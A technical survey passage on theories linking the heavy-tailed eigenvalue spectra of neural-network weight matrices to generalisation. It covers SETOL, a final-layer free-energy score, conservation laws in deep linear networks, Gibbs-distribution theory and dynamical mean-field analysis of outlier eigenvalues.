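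Martin and Hinrichs trained all layers and raised the learning rate in steps from 0.01 to 32 times that value. The test error and α both fell as the rate rose to 16 times its starting value. At 32 times, the first layer's α dropped below 2 and the test error rose sharply. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 1 had almost the same effect. Martin and Hinrichs count this as evidence that α = 2 marks the edge of overfitting. But the training error also rose sharply, whereas an overfitted network has a low training error. A learning rate too high for stable training explains the result equally well.

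They then trained one hidden layer at a time and kept the other frozen:

| Layers trained | Path of α and test error |
|---|---|
| First only | Runs at all learning rates follow one curve; the gain in test error slows once α falls below 2 |
| Both | Each learning rate gives its own curve |
| Second only | α falls to 1.5 and then rebounds; runs from different random starts diverge |

They built the theory for the case in the first row, where only one matrix changes and α predicts the error almost completely, whatever the learning rate. Even in this case the error still falls as α drops below 2, but more slowly, so α = 2 looks like a point of diminishing returns rather than an optimum.

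When both layers train, the first layer's update depends on the error signal that comes back through the second, and the second layer's input depends on the first. The learning rate affects how much each layer learns, so networks with the same α in one layer can differ in the other. The product formula could still hold despite the separate curves, because the second layer's quality could account for the differences. One could plot the test error against the product of the two qualities and check whether all the runs fall on one curve. The test would be difficult because, when Martin and Hinrichs computed Q² directly from the measured cumulants, it followed α closely in the first layer but varied widely between runs in the second.

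The last row is harder to reconcile with independent layers, because freezing one independent layer would not affect the spectrum of the other. With the first layer frozen, the second has to do the learning with 30,000 weights and inputs that it cannot improve, and its spectrum becomes much heavier-tailed than the theory allows for a good layer. The rebound means that the layer passes through the same α at two different stages of training, so α alone does not describe its state. Martin and Hinrichs compare this to hysteresis, in which a material's state depends on its history, and to glasses, which take extremely long to settle.

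They see something similar in large language models. In Falcon-40B, every layer has an α between 2 and 6. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, many layers have an α above 6 and a few are below 2. They suggest that the layers below 2 are overloaded because they compensate for those above 6, which learned little. This is plausible, but it relies on interaction between layers, which the theory leaves out.

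### Correlation traps and grokking

An α below 2 is one of two warning signs in *SETOL*. The other is a correlation trap, an outlier that remains after the entries of the matrix are shuffled. Martin and Hinrichs attribute traps to a few very large weights or to a shift in the average weight, and they produced one by cutting the batch size to 1 or by raising the learning rate. In their pretrained example, the second fully connected layer of VGG16, most of the spectrum looks like that of the shuffled matrix, apart from a small shelf of eigenvalues near the trap. A trap can also distort the fit and give a misleadingly small α.

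They do not fully understand what causes traps. They also do not claim that every trap harms the network, because the average weight can drift harmlessly when nothing in training controls it.

Grokking is a fairer test of the two signs than the learning-rate experiment. In grokking, a network fits its training set perfectly but performs badly on new data for a long time, then suddenly generalises. If training continues far longer, the test accuracy can collapse. Training accuracy is perfect both before the network generalises and after the collapse, so it cannot distinguish these stages. According to Martin and Hinrichs, the spectrum can distinguish them, because one or more layers have an α far above 2 before the network generalises and may have an α far below 2 after the collapse.

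The traps that Prakash and Martin found in their digit classifier also appeared during the collapse. The network was overfitting, since its test accuracy fell while its training accuracy was perfect. This evidence comes from a small network trained under conditions far from those used for large models.

Martin and Hinrichs add that both failing stages may be out of equilibrium, in which case a student–teacher average over a Gibbs distribution may not describe them. The theory's two warning signs are therefore most useful in stages where its derivation may not hold.

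### A free energy from the final layer

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, by Joseph Wilson and colleagues, derives a score with a more standard statistical method. It splits a network into its features, the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the final weight matrix W, which turns d features into m outputs. It then holds the features fixed and draws W from a Gaussian prior. The marginal likelihood is the probability density that this random W assigns to the training labels, and the free energy is its negative logarithm. A low free energy means the features make the labels easy to produce.

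With squared error, this free energy consists of a trace term and a determinant term, the same two that shape the features in the theory of Hodgkinson and colleagues. Both normally require the features of every training example, but Wilson and colleagues show that W alone is enough if training has ended in a particular state:

- The network reproduces the training targets exactly.
- W is the smallest matrix, by sum of squares, that does so.
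- There are more features than outputs, and the features of the whole training set span only m directions.

Under these assumptions the trace of WᵀW gives the first term. Its determinant gives the second, up to a constant that depends only on the labels and therefore cancels between models trained on the same data. What remains is

F = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/λ)

where λ sets the scale of the prior. If one picks the λ that makes F smallest, the free energy becomes a constant plus half the logarithm of a ratio, the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues divided by their geometric mean.

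The assumptions have some support. Weak regularisation pushes a readout towards the smallest exact solution. Late in training, the features of images in the same class often converge to nearly a single point, an effect called neural collapse. The features then span about as many directions as there are classes.

Wilson and colleagues compared the free energy with test accuracy in image classifiers trained on ImageNet and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. They report a strong correlation between the two in large vision and language models, and between the free energy and test error during training.

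Language models do not meet the assumptions, however. Wilson and colleagues note that these models often do not reach zero training loss. Their vocabularies are usually larger than the number of features, so a linear readout cannot reproduce every label exactly. For this case, Wilson and colleagues replace WᵀW with WWᵀ in the formula. This version does not strictly allow comparisons between models of different widths, although they find that it still correlates well.

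Width could produce part of the correlation, because larger models in a family usually perform better. For an untrained readout with 50,000 outputs, the free energy exceeds its minimum by 0.003 with 512 features and by 0.026 with 5,120. Computing the score for untrained layers of the same shapes would show how much of the trend comes from size.

### Heavier or lighter tails

The mean-ratio formula has a surprising consequence. The ratio is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so any spread raises the free energy, whether it comes from very large eigenvalues or very small ones. For a pure power-law spectrum, the two theories rank the exponents in opposite orders:

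| α | Q² per retained eigenvalue, *SETOL* (higher is better) | Free energy above its minimum, Wilson and colleagues (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The free energy of an infinitely large layer diverges as α approaches 2, the value Martin and Hinrichs consider ideal. A real final layer is finite and its spectrum also has a bulk, which changes the free energy's values, but a heavy tail alone still does not improve it.

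Wilson and colleagues obtain a consistent result using the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur family. As the family's shape parameter κ grows, the spectrum moves towards the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law. For each κ there is a best ratio of κ to the scale parameter β. At that ratio, the free energy falls as κ rises, so lighter tails are better. In trained image models, the ratio distinguished underfitting from overfitting. Language models reached the best ratio early, and their κ then increased as they improved.

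The two theories could both be right if the final layer behaves differently from the hidden layers. Martin and Mahoney's metrics average over all the layers of a network, so a theory of the final layer explains only a small part of what they measure. One could try to extend the argument to the hidden layers by treating each one as a readout, with its inputs as the features and its outputs as the labels. But the constant that cancelled would no longer cancel, because it depends on the overlaps between the labels, and two networks trained on the same images have different hidden outputs. Comparing two models would then require knowing those outputs, which would again require data.

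### What the scores explain

Martin and Hinrichs try to explain why metrics such as α work. In their account, training concentrates what the network has learned in the directions of the tail, and α measures how far this has gone. That would explain why α can be useful without any data. The account does not explain why training produces a power law. Martin and Hinrichs also say that for transformers the quality of the power-law fit is often a better guide than α, but the quality of the fit did not show which attention heads mattered in Borodin and colleagues' OLMo 2 models.

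The free energy gives a clearer reason for a link. If W is the smallest exact solution, it is a function of the features and the labels, so its spectrum must carry information about the features. This explanation holds only if W is that solution, which we cannot confirm from the spectrum. An untrained final layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 outputs, the shape used in a common ImageNet model, has a free energy 0.15 above the minimum. That is closer to the minimum than the power law with α = 2.5, which is 0.22 above it.

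*SETOL* applies to a layer only if the power law starts near the point where the logarithms add up to zero, which a reader can check by computing both cutoffs. A second check is to change which other layers train, since the relation between α and test error should still hold. To check the theory of Wilson and colleagues, one can compute the smallest exact readout from the features and labels and compare it with the trained W, but this requires the training data, which the score was meant to make unnecessary.

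## Why layers cannot be treated separately: deep linear networks

*SETOL* assumes that the layers of a network are statistically independent. A deep linear network is the simplest model that shows what this leaves out. It multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them, so it outputs Ax with

A = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁

A single matrix A could compute the same functions as a deep linear network with L weight matrices. But gradient descent on the L matrices behaves differently from gradient descent on A, and the spectrum of each weight matrix depends on L.

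### How the layers affect one another

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product A. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) gives the gradient for layer l:

(W_L ⋯ Wₗ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wₗ₋₁ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ

The factor on the right comes from the lower layers, which produce this layer's input, and the factor on the left comes from the upper layers, which carry its output to the loss. In a network with four layers and one weight per layer, each weight receives G times 0.001 if the weights are all 0.1, and G times 8 if they are all 2. How much a layer learns from a given error therefore depends on the size of the weights in the other layers.

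Many sets of matrices also have the same product, as *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* points out for two layers. In *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, Lindsey and Menon (2025) show that when A is square and has full rank, any such set can be turned into any other by inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between neighbouring layers. With four layers of width 1000, this freedom accounts for 3 million of the network's 4 million weights. One could pick any invertible matrices for the first three layers, with any spectra, and then choose the fourth to give the required product. A theory of the layer spectra therefore has to describe which set training selects.

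The layer spectra do not determine the spectrum of A either. Suppose two layers both have singular values 2 and 0.5. If the second layer amplifies the same direction as the first, the product has singular values 4 and 0.25. If the second layer instead shrinks the direction that the first amplifies and amplifies the one it shrinks, both singular values are 1. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, multiplied random Gaussian matrices, each of which has a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. As they multiplied more matrices, most singular values of the product shrank almost to zero, while a long tail of very large ones remained.

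### The conservation law

Gradient flow, with its infinitely small steps, does select a particular set of matrices. Under gradient flow, each matrix changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. Multiply the equation for layer l + 1 on the left by Wₗ₊₁ᵀ, and the equation for layer l on the right by Wₗᵀ. Both then have the same right-hand side:

Wₗ₊₁ᵀ(dWₗ₊₁/dt) = (dWₗ/dt)Wₗᵀ = −(W_L ⋯ Wₗ₊₁)ᵀ G (Wₗ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ

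Adding the transpose to each side gives the time derivative of Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ on one side and of WₗWₗᵀ on the other. The two derivatives are equal, so

Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ = constant

This law holds for any data and any differentiable loss because G cancels. Arora, Cohen and Hazan use it in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) to find how the product A evolves.

If the initial weights are close to zero, so is the constant, and the network is balanced, meaning that Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ = WₗWₗᵀ throughout training. The matrices WᵀW and WWᵀ always have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so all layers of a balanced network share the same nonzero singular values. The output directions of each layer line up with the input directions of the next, so the singular values multiply, and each layer's singular values are the L-th roots of those of the product A. A singular value of 16 in A becomes 4 in each of two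 layers, or 2 in each of four.

Two layers with singular values 32 and 0.5 would also give a product of 16. But their squares differ by 1023.75, and gradient flow starting near zero cannot create such a difference.

The usual random initial weights are not that small, and they leave some imbalance. Take a network with two layers and one weight in each, a and b, and suppose that a² − b² is 1 at the start and therefore also at the end:

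| Product ab after training | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Only the large product is split almost evenly. In a real layer, the largest eigenvalues could therefore follow the root rule even though the bulk does not.

### Depth changes the tail exponent

The root rule has a direct consequence for heavy tails. Suppose the i-th singular value of A is i^(−γ), up to a constant. Each layer's singular values then fall as i^(−γ/L), and its weight spectrum, which contains their squares, falls as i^(−2γ/L). The number of eigenvalues above λ is λ^(−L/(2γ)), so their density falls as λ^(−α) with

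α = 1 + L/(2γ)

| Depth L | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

For L = 2 the formula gives α = 1 + 1/γ, the same as for the quadratic network, whose matrix S is also a product of two factors.

This model has no universal exponent. Two networks that compute the same function have different values of α if their depths differ, and doubling the depth doubles α − 1. All layers have α = 2 only if γ = L/2, so a task that gives α = 2 at depth 4 gives α = 3 at depth 8. A smaller α therefore does not indicate a better model when the networks have different depths.

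Depth also makes a power law harder to detect. With γ = 1, the largest singular value of A is 1,000 times the thousandth. In each layer's weight spectrum, the ratio between the largest and the thousandth eigenvalue is 1,000 at depth 2, 32 at depth 4 and 5.6 at depth 8. A ratio of 5.6 is too small to distinguish a power law reliably from other curves.

These results follow from a linear model with balanced layers, and real networks differ from it. The model predicts the same α in every layer, but Martin and Hinrichs found layers with α above 6 and others with α below 2 in the 65-billion-parameter Llama model. A nonlinear network also has no single product matrix from which to measure γ. Still, a theory that gives one value of α for good networks of every depth would have to explain why nothing like the root rule holds in those networks.

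### How fast singular values grow

Saxe and colleagues worked out how the singular values of A grow when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the layers start balanced and aligned with the task. Each singular value u then evolves separately towards its target s:

τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The formula follows from u = a^L, where a is the singular value in each layer. The gradient for one layer is proportional to a^(L−1), because of the other L − 1 layers, and converting a change in a into a change in u brings in another factor of La^(L−1).

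With one layer, the factor in front of s − u is 1, and all singular values approach their targets at the same relative rate. With two or more layers, a small u grows slowly, then speeds up as it gets larger. If a two-layer network starts with u at a small value ε, learning takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so the network learns strong relationships between input and output (those with large s) first.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) extended the law to any smooth loss and to singular vectors that rotate during training. Each singular value still changes at a rate proportional to Lu^(2−2/L), multiplied by the component of the loss gradient along its singular vectors.

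Solving the equation for two singular values with targets 1 and 0.5, both starting at 0.001, shows the effect of depth. The table gives the state at the moment when the stronger one reaches 0.9:

| Depth L | Weaker singular value of A | Squared singular values in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.81 and 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.90 and 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.95 and 0.06 |

If training stopped here, the single-layer network would have learned 90% of the weaker direction and the four-layer network less than 1%. Depth favours low-rank solutions. But the gap is much smaller in the weight spectrum of each layer. At depth 4, the two singular values of A differ by a factor of more than 200, while the eigenvalues in each layer differ by a factor of about 15.

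Arora and colleagues tested the preference for low rank on matrix completion, in which a network has to reconstruct a matrix from some of its entries. They used 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. When few entries were known, networks of depth 3 and 4 reconstructed the matrix much better than those of depth 2. Depth 4 gave almost the same results as depth 3. When many entries were known, all three depths did well.

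Saxe and colleagues also trained a small tanh network on 32 orthogonal input patterns. Its learning curves had the S-shape that the linear theory predicts, with some delay. They caution that the agreement probably depends on the task, and that a network whose weights start small is nearly linear only early in training.

### Weight decay in a deep network

Without weight decay, the preference for low rank comes from the path that training takes. Weight decay adds an explicit preference, and it too depends on depth. Lindsey and Menon prove that among all sets of matrices with the same full-rank product, the balanced ones have the smallest sum of squared weights. Each layer of a balanced set contributes the sum of s^(2/L) over the singular values s of A, so penalising the squared weights amounts to penalising

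L Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L)

For L = 2 this is twice the nuclear norm. For deeper networks the power is below 1, which penalises many small singular values more heavily than a few large ones.

The earlier example of a network trained to reproduce singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, with decay strength λ = 0.5, can be extended to four layers. The best singular value p of the product now minimises ½(y − p)² + √p, where y is the target:

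| Target | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The four-layer network loses the middle direction but shrinks the strongest one least. In this network, targets below 1.5 give a singular value of zero and a target just above 1.5 gives 1, so the best solution has no singular values strictly between 0 and 1. At depth 2, the singular values fall continuously to zero as the target weakens. A gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue would therefore be a sign of a deep network at the minimum of its penalised loss.

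But training may not reach that minimum. In a four-layer network with small weights, the gradient of the loss shrinks as the cube of the weights, while weight decay shrinks only in proportion to them, so decay is always the stronger of the two near zero. For the target of 3, the singular value in each layer has to start above about 0.41, or it decays to zero and the network learns nothing in that direction. With two layers, any positive starting value is enough. The end point of training can therefore depend on the initial weights in a deeper network, unlike in the two-layer quadratic network.

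Gradient flow without weight decay also favours low rank, but Arora and colleagues show that it does not in general minimise the same penalty. In an exactly solvable setting, networks of every depth that start near zero converge to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which in some cases is not even a local minimum of the penalty with a power below 1. But in matrix completion experiments with few known entries, the networks reached solutions with a lower rank and a larger nuclear norm than the solution that minimises the nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues suspect that no single norm describes the preference for low rank and that one has to follow the path of training.

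### Where the conservation law breaks down

**Finite steps.** For a step of size η, the law fails by an amount that one can write down exactly. If gₗ is the gradient for layer l, the terms proportional to η cancel, and the difference Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ changes by

η²(gₗ₊₁ᵀgₗ₊₁ − gₗgₗᵀ)

This is tiny for small steps. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) bounds the error under SGD by a term proportional to the square of the step size.

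Large steps reduce the imbalance between layers. When η exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, gradient descent overshoots the minimum and oscillates. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025), small learning rates roughly preserve the imbalance, while rates close to the stability limit reduce it until the oscillations die out. Somewhat above the limit, the oscillations continue and the imbalance falls to zero. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, add that step size matters mainly when the layers start far from balance. If they start near zero, large and small steps lead to similarly balanced layers.

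Step size has a bigger effect on networks with parallel branches, whose outputs add up. Kim and Lee studied two branches of 20 layers each, trained together to learn a singular value of 1. Under gradient flow or small steps, the branch with slightly larger initial weights ends up with a singular value of 1 and the other with almost 0. This solution has a sharpness of 20, so it is unstable when the learning rate exceeds 0.1. Splitting the signal equally lowers the sharpness to 10.7, so that solution is stable up to a learning rate of 0.187. Between these rates, training first concentrates the signal in one branch and then moves part of it to the other. As the learning rate nears 0.187, both branches approach 0.5, or 0.97 in each layer, but the network still computes the same function. Kim and Lee saw the same change in a tanh network with two branches of three layers.

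Gradient noise from small batches does not break the law in the limit of small steps, because the gradient of any batch contains the other layers in the same way as the full gradient. At finite step size, the only violation is the η² term, which noisy gradients make larger. Independent noise on every weight does break the law, because it makes the imbalance change randomly. *From SGD to Spectra* and the simplest Dyson model assume this independent noise, so they would incorrectly predict how a deep network's singular values are divided among its layers, even with the right amount of noise.

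**Weight decay.** With decay of strength λ, the imbalance shrinks as e^(−2λt), while the contribution of the initial weights shrinks as e^(−λt). When that contribution has fallen to 14% of its original size, the imbalance has fallen to 2%.

**Momentum and Adam.** *Keep the Momentum* (2024) reports that the conserved quantities under momentum involve the velocities of the weights as well as the weights, so they no longer fix the balance between layers. Marcotte and colleagues also examined a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. They found no conservation law for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when every matrix is a single number.

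The full law for a pair of layers holds only if there is no nonlinearity between them. With ReLU, one can still multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function. This leaves one conserved quantity per hidden unit, the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. A layer of 1,000 ReLU units therefore has only 1,000 conserved quantities, compared with 500,500 for a linear layer of the same width. If the initial weights are small, the ReLU law still forces neighbouring layers to have the same sum of squared weights, but not the same spectrum.

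The linear law does apply exactly to the query and key matrices of an attention head, because they act only through their product. Gradient flow therefore keeps QᵀQ − KᵀK constant. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, leave the laws within a block unchanged. But Marcotte and colleagues prove that in convolutional residual networks no such law links neighbouring layers in different blocks, so in these networks the root rule could hold at most within a block.

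Checking whether two adjacent layers are balanced is easy and requires only their weights. The check compares the eigenvalues of WₗWₗᵀ with those of Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁, and then the eigenvectors, because layers can have the same singular values without being aligned. For an attention head, the matrices to compare are QᵀQ and KᵀK. If the largest eigenvalues clearly differ, the root rule does not apply.

### Integrating out one layer at a time

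Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, assume that the trained weights follow a Gibbs distribution, rather than modelling training as gradient flow from tiny weights. The distribution combines a Gaussian prior of variance σ² on every weight with a squared error on P training examples. Their network has L hidden layers of width N and a single output. P, N and the number of inputs N₀ all grow in proportion. The paper concentrates on zero temperature, where the network fits the training data exactly.

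The difficulty is that the weights of all the layers multiply one another, so one cannot average over all of them at once. Li and Sompolinsky average over one layer at a time, starting at the output:

1. The output is linear in the output weights, so averaging over them is an ordinary Gaussian integral. What remains depends on the hidden layers only through the kernel, a P × P matrix of the overlaps between the top hidden layer's responses to each pair of training examples.
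2. Averaging over the top hidden weight matrix gives an expression of the same form, with the kernel of the layer below. The whole effect of the removed layer is to multiply this kernel by a single number.
3. Repeating this down to the input leaves only the kernel of the inputs, K₀, multiplied by u₀^L.

The order parameter u₀ solves

1 − u₀/σ² = (P/N)(1 − r₀/u₀^L), with r₀ = YᵀK₀⁻¹Y/P

where Y contains the training labels. The number r₀ is small when a linear function of the inputs can produce the labels with small weights.

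The equation gives the network's predictions for new inputs. At zero temperature, the average prediction is the same as that of a linear model without hidden layers, whatever the width and depth. The variance around this average is the linear model's variance multiplied by u₀^L. In an infinitely wide network with σ = 1, u₀^L is 1. For P/N = 0.5 and r₀ = 0.25, it is 0.68 with one hidden layer and 0.41 with four, so in this case a narrower or deeper network has less variable predictions and a lower test error. If r₀ were above 1, narrower networks would do worse. Unlike most of the theories above, this one makes no assumption about the distribution of the inputs. It also gives the average kernel of every hidden layer.

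It does not give a learned weight spectrum, because training barely changes the spectrum in this limit. The P training examples impose on the order of N constraints, while each weight matrix has on the order of N² entries, so to leading order training does not change the variances and covariances of the weights. The bulk of the spectrum stays Marchenko–Pastur, even though the network fits its training data perfectly and generalises differently from an infinitely wide one.

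The spectrum can still have an outlier, because the formula for the average kernel contains an extra rank-one term proportional to YYᵀ. With one hidden layer, this term corresponds to a rank-one signal in W/√N with squared strength σ²(P/N)r₀/u₀, which is 0.18 in the example above. The BBP threshold for the squared strength is √(N₀/N) when σ = 1. The theory requires N₀ to be larger than P, so the threshold in the example is at least 0.71. The signal is therefore too weak to produce an outlier, and the spectrum of the trained layer looks untrained. Labels that require larger weights, and hence a larger r₀, could produce one.

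The two theories of the same network predict opposite spectra. Gradient flow from tiny weights produces layers made up almost entirely of what they learned. With a prior of ordinary size and P proportional to N, the Gibbs distribution leaves the random bulk almost unchanged. Reducing σ brings the Gibbs spectrum closer to the gradient-flow one, because the label-dependent part of each kernel grows relative to the rest, and it grows faster in the higher layers. Neither theory describes how the spectrum changes during training from ordinary random weights. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) does so in the proportional limit.

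Li and Sompolinsky also tried their equations on ReLU networks, replacing the input kernel with the one for an infinitely wide ReLU network and still correcting it with a single number. The predicted test errors agreed well with simulations for one to about five hidden layers, and were much better than the infinite-width theory's. The agreement failed for deeper networks and when the number of weights was barely enough to fit the training data. They suggest that in a deep nonlinear network, averaging over a layer changes the shape of the kernel below as well as its size, so a single number cannot capture the effect of the layers above.

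## Deep nonlinear networks at very large width

Li and Sompolinsky's theory describes the end of training, and its single-number correction fails in deep nonlinear networks. Lauditi and colleagues follow the weight spectrum of every hidden layer during training, in nonlinear networks of any depth. They do this by letting the layers become infinitely wide while the input size, batch size and number of training steps stay fixed.

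### A random matrix plus a fixed number of terms

Each hidden layer has N units. If h is the vector of inputs to the last hidden layer and φ is the nonlinearity, the network's output is

f = w·φ(h) / (γN)

where w is the vector of readout weights and γ sets the output scale. All weights start with variance 1. Dividing by N instead of √N is characteristic of the mean-field scaling, also called μP (maximal update parametrization). With random weights, w·φ(h) is only about √N, so the output starts close to zero. To produce outputs of ordinary size, the features and the readout have to line up with each other, so the hidden layers must change. The learning rate is ηγ²N, which compensates for the small gradients.

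After T steps of SGD with B examples each, a hidden weight matrix is

W = W₀ + (ηγ / (B√N)) Σ Δ g φᵀ

The sum has one rank-one term for each example in each step. Here φ is the vector of features that enters the layer, Δ is the prediction error, and g is the backward signal, which measures how strongly the output depends on each unit above the layer.

The entries of g and φ are of order 1, so a term changes a typical weight by an amount of order 1/√N, or about 1% of its initial size for N = 10,000. But these small changes are aligned, and together they give the term a singular value of order √N. The largest singular value of W₀ is of the same order, so the signal can be comparable in size to the bulk at any width.

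The sum has S = BT terms, and adding a matrix of rank S can move at most S singular values past any given point. If N grows while S stays fixed, this is a vanishing fraction of the spectrum, so the bulk of the histogram keeps its initial Marchenko–Pastur shape and training can only add outliers.

### Updates that depend on the initial weights

The BBP formula requires the signal to be independent of the noise, but in a trained network the signal depends on it. The layers below W receive gradients that have passed backwards through W₀, so the features φ soon depend on W₀. The layers above W adapt to inputs that W₀ produced, so the backward signals g also depend on W₀.

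This dependence can matter as much as the size of the update. Suppose an update strengthens a square layer's response to a unit input vector v, so that W = W₀ + cW₀vvᵀ. The added term has strength θ = c, and the BBP formula for a square matrix gives a threshold of 1. But the update multiplies the layer's response to v by 1 + c, and an outlier appears once (1 + c)² exceeds 2, at c ≈ 0.41. At c = 1, the largest eigenvalue of X is 5.33, while the BBP formula puts it at the edge, 4. If c is negative, an outlier appears only once |c| exceeds 2.41.

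### Two levels of equations

Lauditi and colleagues first solve for the training dynamics using dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method physicists developed for disordered magnets. In a very wide layer, the other units affect each unit only through averages over the whole layer, and these averages do not fluctuate. So the units behave like independent draws from one random process, and the theory needs to describe only one typical unit per layer.

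The description uses two kinds of averages. A correlation function C(t,s) is the average product of a feature at step t and the same unit's feature at step s. A response function R(t,s) measures how much a feature at step t would change if one slightly perturbed the signal that the unit received at step s. Backward signals have their own C and R. With one example per step, the input to a typical unit in layer l is

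hₗ(t) = u(t) + Σ_{s<t} [Rₗ₋₁(t,s) + ηγΔ(s) Cₗ₋₁(t,s)] gₗ(s)

where u is Gaussian noise whose covariance over time is Cₗ₋₁. The noise comes from the random initial weights. The R term is an echo: the unit's earlier backward signals went down through W₀, changed the features below, and return through the same weights. The C term comes from the weight updates.

The backward signals obey a similar equation that contains averages from the layer above. Each layer's averages therefore depend on the layers on both sides, so one has to solve for all of them together. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived these training equations in 2022.

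The second level finds the spectrum. It introduces an imaginary probe vector that evolves under X = WᵀW/N and calculates how the probe responds to a small push. The response averaged over all directions gives the bulk, which is the Marchenko–Pastur law. The probe's overlap with the features and backward signals diverges at the outliers. The result is a matrix A(z) with 4S rows and 4S columns, built from the four functions C and R and from G(z), the average of 1/(z − λ) over the bulk. The outliers are the values of z beyond the edge at which

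det A(z) = 0

For a square layer with a single term, the condition simplifies if φ does not depend on W₀ and its entries have mean square 1. Let θ² be the mean square of the entries of the update's other factor, and let r be the response of that factor to W₀φ. An outlier then exists if k = 1 + θ² + 2r exceeds 2, and it lies at k + k/(k − 1). With r = 0, this is the BBP formula. In the example above, θ = r = c, so k = (1 + c)².

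The derivation uses a path integral, which is standard in physics but not rigorous, so the evidence that it is correct comes from simulations.

### When an outlier leaves the bulk

Lauditi and colleagues define the BBP time as the number of steps after which det A(z) = 0 first has a solution. Each step adds to the signal a term proportional to ηγ times the current error, so the signal grows quickly at first and stops growing once the network fits its data. If the signal is still below the threshold at that point, no outlier ever appears.

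The output scale γ controls how far the signal can grow. Because the network divides its output by γ, the features and readout must align γ times as strongly to produce the same output. When γ is close to zero, tiny weight changes are enough, so the hidden features hardly change, which theorists call lazy training.

A two-layer linear network shows this exactly. It computes w·Wx/(γN), and its target is β·x, where β is a unit vector. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and N is much larger than the input dimension D. Let p = Wβ be the hidden layer's response to the target direction. Under gradient flow, p changes in proportion to w and w changes in proportion to p. The length of p + w therefore grows by the same factor by which the length of p − w shrinks, and the two lengths have a constant product. Since |p| and |w| also stay equal, by the conservation law for linear layers, the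 final condition p·w = γN gives

|p|²/N = √(1 + γ²)

This is the eigenvalue of X in the direction β at the end of training. The eigenvalue in this direction starts at 1, and all the others stay at 1.

The third column of the table gives the eigenvalue that an update of the same size would produce if it were independent of W₀. The last column assumes η = 0.01 and a layer 100 times as wide as the input, and neglects the small effect of finite width on training.

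| Output scale γ | Final eigenvalue | If the update were independent of W₀ | Steps until an outlier appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 1.02 | never |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.22 | about 30 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 2.28 | 9 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 7.35 | 3 |

All four networks learn the target perfectly, but the first has a spectrum that looks like an untrained network's. At γ = 1, the dependence on W₀ accounts for almost half of the eigenvalue's growth.

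### Tests on nonlinear networks

Lauditi and colleagues tested the full theory mainly on a tanh network with three hidden layers and ten inputs, trained by gradient descent. The target was z + z²/2, where z is the projection of the input onto one direction. The equations predicted both the correlations between hidden features and the path of the largest eigenvalue in the hidden layers. The determinant condition also predicted the irregular path of the largest eigenvalue in a network with two hidden layers, trained on a fresh random batch at each step.

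They also trained five-block ResNets, image networks with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 2048. They used the μP scaling and plain SGD for 1,000 steps, with 128 images per step. In the layer they examined, the second convolution of the first block, the bulk of the spectrum stayed where it was and a few outliers emerged. The outliers moved in nearly the same way at every width.

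This second test supports the picture of a fixed bulk with outliers, but it doesn't check the predicted positions of the outliers. The calculation time grows as the cube of the number of rank-one terms. For 1,000 steps of 128 images there are 128,000 terms, so A(z) has 512,000 rows and would take about 2 terabytes to store in double precision. One would also have to examine it at many values of z.

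The argument about rank cannot explain the ResNet result either. With the usual 3 × 3 filters, flattening the layer at width 256 gives a matrix with 768 columns, and 128,000 terms are more than enough to change its entire spectrum. The bulk must have survived because most of the terms pointed in a few shared directions, as Lauditi and colleagues expect in practice.

### Width and the largest stable learning rate

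The infinite-width theory cannot explain how training depends on width, since all sufficiently wide networks behave alike in it. To study this dependence, Lauditi and colleagues use deep linear networks with Gaussian inputs and a linear teacher. They work in the proportional limit, where the width N, the input dimension D and the number of examples grow together, while the number of outputs C and the number of steps T stay fixed.

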